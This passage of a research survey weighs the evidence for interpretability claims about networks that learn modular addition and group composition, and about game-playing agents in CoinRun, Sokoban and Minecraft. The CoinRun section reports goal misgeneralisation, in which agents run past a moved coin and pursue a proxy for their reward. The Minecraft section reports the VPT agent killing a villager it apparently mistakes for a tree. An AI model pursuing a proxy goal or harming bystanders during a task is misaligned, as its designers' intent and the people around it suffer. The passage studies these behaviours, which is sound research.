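The approximate cosets are mostly a redescription of the finding that each first-layer unit computes waves of one frequency, which Nanda and colleagues had already reported for most units in their network. If we arrange the numbers in the order in which a wave passes through them, an approximate coset is any unbroken run, of almost any length. The numbers on which a single wave is positive always form such a run, so the theorem that first-layer units activate on approximate cosets follows almost directly from the earlier finding. McCracken and colleagues call their algorithm a template that leaves room for different implementations, which is why it can cover both the clock and the pizza.

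The finding that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically is a discovery because it could have been false, and for some networks it is. One-layer MLPs that receive each number as a separate input, without learned embeddings, use every available frequency (29 for n = 59). Adding embeddings or another layer sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. The finding is therefore a claim about how often the pattern appears in certain architectures, and trained, competent networks outside those architectures are exceptions.

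*On the geometry and topology of representations*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, makes the stronger claim that the clock does not occur naturally. It compared 703 networks of each of four architectures. In the first layer, before the ReLU, networks with fixed and with learned attention both formed the disc of midpoints that Zhong and colleagues associated with the pizza. So did a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

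This is good evidence that the clock account is wrong about the first layer. It doesn't fully explain why Zhong and colleagues' two example networks behaved differently. The scores for correct answers depended strongly on a − b in one and much less in the other, so the later steps may still differ. The torus is also an exception, which the paper addresses by noting that the disc is a projection of it. Describing both as versions of one shape is accurate but makes the claim broader and less informative.

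McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group learn exact or approximate coset circuits. They tested only modular addition and relied on work by Stander and colleagues for permutations, so the conjecture remains untested on other groups.

### What training must produce

Researchers have begun to prove why these patterns appear. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input. They prove that, for any finite group and almost any random starting weights, training drives each unit towards a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The weights take the form bᵀρ(g)v, as in Wu and colleagues' account, but the theorem doesn't establish that the vectors b form a ρ-set.

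For modular addition, they also prove that a unit is equally likely to end up with any frequency. It ends up with the one that is dominant in its starting weights. This explains how the seed can determine what a unit learns even when the task, data and architecture stay the same.

The proof assumes an idealised, continuous form of training on the complete answer table, starting with small output scores. The networks that Nanda, Chughtai and their colleagues studied had ReLU units and were trained on only part of the table, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Like the earlier theorem about maximum margins, it describes the solutions that training favours and doesn't show that the task requires them.

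*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studies networks that combine longer sequences of elements. Its theory predicts that they learn lower-dimensional representations first, which the paper calls a form of strong universality. The effect is slight for two elements, which would explain why Chughtai and colleagues found no strict order. Predicting the learning order is a narrower claim than strong universality in its original sense, because networks that learn in the same order can still end up with different representations.

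### The accounts side by side

| Account | Models examined | Kind of claim supported | What overturned or refined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding by rotation (Nanda and colleagues) | One transformer in detail, with checks on others | Existence, and frequency for similar transformers | The pizza algorithm; later doubts about the first layer |
| Clock and pizza (Zhong and colleagues) | Transformers with varied attention, width and depth | Frequency, among networks with circular embeddings | The same disc in the first layer of both kinds |
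| Multiplying matrices (Chughtai and colleagues) | One S₅ network in detail, 50 seeds on S₅, and four seeds for each of seven groups and two architectures | Frequency, for units that carry single representations | Cosets explain much of the same evidence; ρ-sets supply the missing detail |
| Cosets (Stander and colleagues) | 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆ | Frequency, for units that concentrate on cosets | Bounds of 0% showed that the account was incomplete |
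| ρ-sets (Wu and colleagues) | 100 networks on S₅ | Existence, with tight bounds for 45 networks; frequency of roughly half | Departures in another 45 networks |
| Approximate remainders (McCracken and colleagues) | MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and many moduli | Frequency, for a looser description | MLPs without embeddings use every frequency |
| One representation per unit (He and colleagues) | All two-layer networks that meet the theorem's conditions | Near-certainty under one idealised form of training | Not yet extended to ReLU units or partial data |

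## Worked case: agents that play CoinRun, Sokoban and Minecraft

A game-playing agent might see too many different screens for anyone to list, so researchers can't test an explanation of the agent on every input, the way they can for networks that combine permutations. Agents also take much longer to train, and most studies examine only a few of them.

### The features of one CoinRun network

CoinRun is a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and must avoid buzzsaws, enemies and other obstacles. Its only reward is for collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like.

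In 2020, interpretability researchers trained a network on CoinRun for about two billion time steps. The network has no memory. It uses a single image to compute a probability for each action and a value, which estimates how likely the agent is to reach the coin, discounted for delay. The agent failed on about one level in 200.

The team measured how much each part of a hidden layer contributed to the value. Let a be the layer's activations and F(a) the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The contribution of activation aᵢ is

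cᵢ = aᵢ · ∫ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα, integrated from α = 0 to 1.

These contributions add up to F(a) − F(0). The team took the contributions from several thousand images, reduced them to a few directions, and labelled each direction by the image patches that activated it most. Some directions responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

To test the labels, the team edited the network's weights. If v is the buzzsaw direction, multiplying the activations by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes their component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Over 10,000 levels, the edit raised failures caused by buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% without increasing other failures. But when the team made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The edited network must have had another way of detecting buzzsaws, which the account leaves out.

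### The diversity hypothesis

The team found interpretable features mainly in the layer that located objects, and the arrangement of objects was what varied between levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that varied training data are necessary, and usually sufficient, for a network to form interpretable features. Under this hypothesis, the data must vary at the same level of abstraction as the features, such as the level of whole objects. To test it, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers, who were not told the number of levels, then scored how interpretable eight features of each network were. The table gives averages over both networks and both researchers.

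| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All 14 networks completed over 99% of their training levels, so if competence is measured on those levels, competent CoinRun agents often lack interpretable features. Only the six networks trained on at least 10,000 levels completed at least 95% of unseen levels, and both researchers judged most of their features interpretable. A claim about competent agents therefore has to specify whether competence is measured on training levels or unseen ones.

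The scores are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of levels from the value graphs, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. The team considers the hypothesis far from proven. Randomising the objects' appearance didn't help a visualisation method that had produced only clouds of colour, so the claim that diversity is sufficient has less support than the claim that it is necessary.

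### Seeking the coin or running right

The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that seeks the coin would make almost the same moves as one that runs right. More episodes of ordinary play would not show which of these the agent is doing. The network has a coin detector that usually raises the value, but this does not establish that the agent seeks the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two accounts by training agents with the coin in its usual place and then moving it. The agents still avoided obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

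An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by calculating how many coins an agent would collect if the coins were invisible. Their agents missed fewer coins than this baseline predicts, so it would be too strong to say they ignored the coin completely. A raw success rate can mislead without such a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

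"Runs right" is also ambiguous, because each level ends in a wall and the agent could be heading either right or to the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The network's value estimate, however, was highest just before the wall, and a coin made no significant difference to it. The part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone relying only on the value estimate would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

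The 114 cases put an upper limit of 2.6% on the rate of exceptions among such episodes, but they don't limit the rate among training runs. Langosco and colleagues report that the misgeneralisation was consistent across multiple seeds but don't say how many, so readers can't calculate that limit.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic result, including in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues found signs that their agents' internal state did not represent the coin at all. This doesn't contradict the discovery of a coin detector in the 2020 network, which was trained differently, but it does mean that such a detector may not be a general feature of CoinRun agents. Even an agent that has one may still run to the right, because a feature can affect the value estimate without affecting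 the choice of action.

The behaviour depends strongly on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2% of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, it kept using the location as a guide until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large region. So the amount of variation needed in training differs between games.

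### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, an agent for such games that has no built-in game simulator or search procedure. A DRC(D, N) network has D recurrent layers and runs them N times before each move. Each layer's memory is a stack of 32 maps of the board, called channels, so it holds 32 numbers for every square.

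*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that Guez and colleagues found the agent solved more levels if it had extra time before its first move. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. An agent that planned would benefit from this time, but so might one whose learned rules of thumb took several steps to settle on a move.

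Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside one DRC(3,3) agent. They guessed that the agent stored, for each square, the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, if it ever would. To test this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a score wₖ · g for each answer k from the memory values g around a square. Probes that used the memory values at a square and its eight neighbours had F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.94 for the four directions, where 1 is perfect. Probes given only the board scored 0.40 to 0.42.

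Researchers can also use this method to reject a guess. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stored its plan as a list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". They rejected this idea because probes predicted these moves only slightly better from the agent's memory than from the board alone.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short and a long route, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They changed the memory at selected squares to

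g′ = g + wₖ,

marking the short route as "never" and pointing the start of the long route in the right direction. When the choice concerned the agent's own path, it took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited. When it concerned a box's path, the figure was 56% to 81%. Edits from random probes succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent and 4% to 32% for boxes.

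These figures are averages over five probes trained on the same agent, not over five agents. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

### A stricter test on ordinary levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) network and intervened on difficult standard levels. They made the smallest change that raised a probe's output to a chosen level α:

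h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²,

where h is the memory and p the probe's direction. Changing a box's planned direction changed its actual movement in 49.3% of cases. The figure was 82.5% if they tried all three alternative directions and counted success with any of them. For the agent's own path, the corresponding figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

These results are much lower than Bush and colleagues' results for the agent's path, but the two teams used different levels, edits and definitions of success. Anyone claiming that the plan controls the agent should therefore specify the test. The network tended to resist edits that would trap a box, and it usually formed a better plan once the editing stopped.

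Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in circles early in a level. They suspected this gave it time to plan, and found that the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during circles, compared with 1.37 at other times. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. They then trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, testing four penalties with three seeds each. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents stood still instead of circling.

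### From the plan to the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues analysed the same network further and found that they could read the plan without probes. In a "box down" channel, for example, strong activation at a square means the agent will push a box down from there.

The weights between channels extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

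Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying paths. When they prevented these channels from retaining information between steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the success rate by 10.5%. To check that the number of channels didn't explain this difference, they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the success rate fell by 41.3%.

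Researchers disagree about whether this process is a search. Bush and colleagues inspected decoded plans and thought the process strongly resembled a search that works from both ends and develops several plans in parallel. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no representation of a plan's value.

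In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tested how the network chooses by putting two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, it chose the shorter. The network therefore usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target sooner, not because it compares the lengths of complete routes.

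### Counting the Sokoban agents

Apart from the networks trained with different penalties for standing still, these studies examined the following agents.

| Network | Number trained | Evidence about plans |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues | 1 | Probes, channels, weights and interventions |
| DRC(3,3), four more seeds, Taufeeque and colleagues | 4 | Channels and weights |
| DRC(3,3), Bush and colleagues | 1 | Probes and interventions |
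| DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues | 1 of each | Probes and interventions |
| DRC(1,1), Taufeeque and colleagues | 1 | Probes and interventions |
| ResNet, a network without memory, both teams | 1 each | Probes and interventions |
| DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, Bush and colleagues | 1 | Probes |

That makes 11 networks trained on Sokoban. For the four extra seeds, Taufeeque and colleagues labelled channels automatically by how well each one predicted future moves. They found 28 to 38 planning channels in each of the five networks, and similar weights for extending paths. With no exceptions among five networks, the 95% upper bound on the share of exceptions is 45%. The evidence for competition between directions is less clear, because the paper reports it for all the networks in one place and for "most" of them in another. One exception among the five would raise the bound to 66%.

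The labelling procedure also searches over several positions and signs for each channel, so some channels may pass by chance. Running it on untrained networks would show how many. The causal evidence for path channels comes from one network, because the four extra networks received no interventions.

The other architectures support a broader but less specific claim, that the networks share a kind of plan but not its location. In DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues could reliably read the box plan only in layers 6 to 8. In their ResNet, the plan became more accurate up to about layer 10, but editing it worked very well in the first layer. All of these networks process the board with convolutions, which apply the same weights at every square and make it easy to store a plan as a map. Finding such a plan in a network without this structure would be stronger evidence that the task favours it. The theorems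 about agents with many goals don't establish this either, because a Sokoban agent has only one goal.

Bush and colleagues also changed the task. In Mini PacMan, where an agent eats food and avoids ghosts, they found little sign of the representation they had first looked for. After some experimentation, they could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. Because they chose this description after seeing the agent's data, it needs testing on a new agent.

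### One Minecraft agent and a villager

VPT is a network with 250 million weights that plays Minecraft from images of the screen. Its developers first trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, which it does in about 2% of episodes. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues studied a single checkpoint of it in *Interpretability in Action* (2024).

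The agent's memory covers only 6.4 seconds, although it takes 3 to 10 minutes to get a diamond pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues found that its attention heads focus on the last few frames and on certain older ones, such as the moment when a block breaks. They speculate that the older frames help the agent recognise which stage of the task it has reached. When they erased its memory at every step, it chopped one log with difficulty and crafted nothing. This result shows that the agent needs its memory, but not that it uses the older frames in the way they suggest.

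Jucys and colleagues also suspected that the agent recognised trees by superficial cues. They placed a brown-clothed villager under leaves and logs and held it there with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent killed the villager with about 20 punches.

The researchers conclude that the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. This is plausible, but the villager was also stationary and beneath real logs, so it isn't clear which cue caused the attack. In a preliminary test, they allowed the agent to attack only when its policy gave that action a probability of at least 99%. The agent left the villager alone but still chopped a tree, which suggests that it may distinguish between them to some extent. It then got stuck while trying to dig.

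Rare behaviour can also mislead. The first time Jucys and colleagues gave the agent enough logs to make a crafting table, it dropped them and went to look for trees. It didn't do this again for more than 500 further episodes. If they had stopped after the first episode, they might have described an unusual action as the agent's normal response.

Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat", and note that retraining VPT with another seed might change how it treats the villager. They also briefly tested STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that follows written instructions, and easily got it to chop village houses. They suggest such behaviour may be common. But chopping houses is different from what VPT did to the villager, and STEVE-1 inherits much of VPT's training, so the test isn't an independent replication. Many Minecraft houses also contain wood,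 so STEVE-1 may not be mistaking them for something else.

### What the evidence supports

| Game | Broad claim | Claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Agents learn to run right instead of seeking the coin. | Some agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end run past it when it is elsewhere. Varying its position in training can prevent this. |
| Sokoban | Recurrent agents learn to plan. | All five DRC(3,3) networks examined had channels that predicted future moves. In one of them, changing these channels usually changed the agent's next move. |
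| Minecraft | VPT mistakes villagers for trees. | One VPT checkpoint killed a brown-clothed villager held in place under leaves and logs in roughly 30% of episodes. |

For CoinRun, the useful experiment that needs the least compute requires no new training. The weights of the 2020 networks are public, so researchers could test them on levels with a moved coin and see whether the networks with a coin detector go to the coin. Estimating how often a training procedure produces agents that run past the coin would take more compute. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 GPU hours per training run, so the 29 agreeing runs required to support a claim about 90% of agents would take about 870 GPU hours.

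For Sokoban, researchers could repeat the channel interventions on the four extra networks that Taufeeque and colleagues already trained. If the interventions worked in all four, the upper bound on the share of networks that are exceptions to the causal claim would fall from 95% to 45%.

For Minecraft, researchers could keep the villager in place and either remove the leaves and logs or change the colour of the villager's clothes. An episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time, so 100 episodes under each condition would take about 50 hours. That would be enough to detect a fall in the killing rate from 30% to 10%, and would help identify which cue triggers the attack in this checkpoint. Researchers would have to train VPT again to find out whether other training runs produce the same behaviour.
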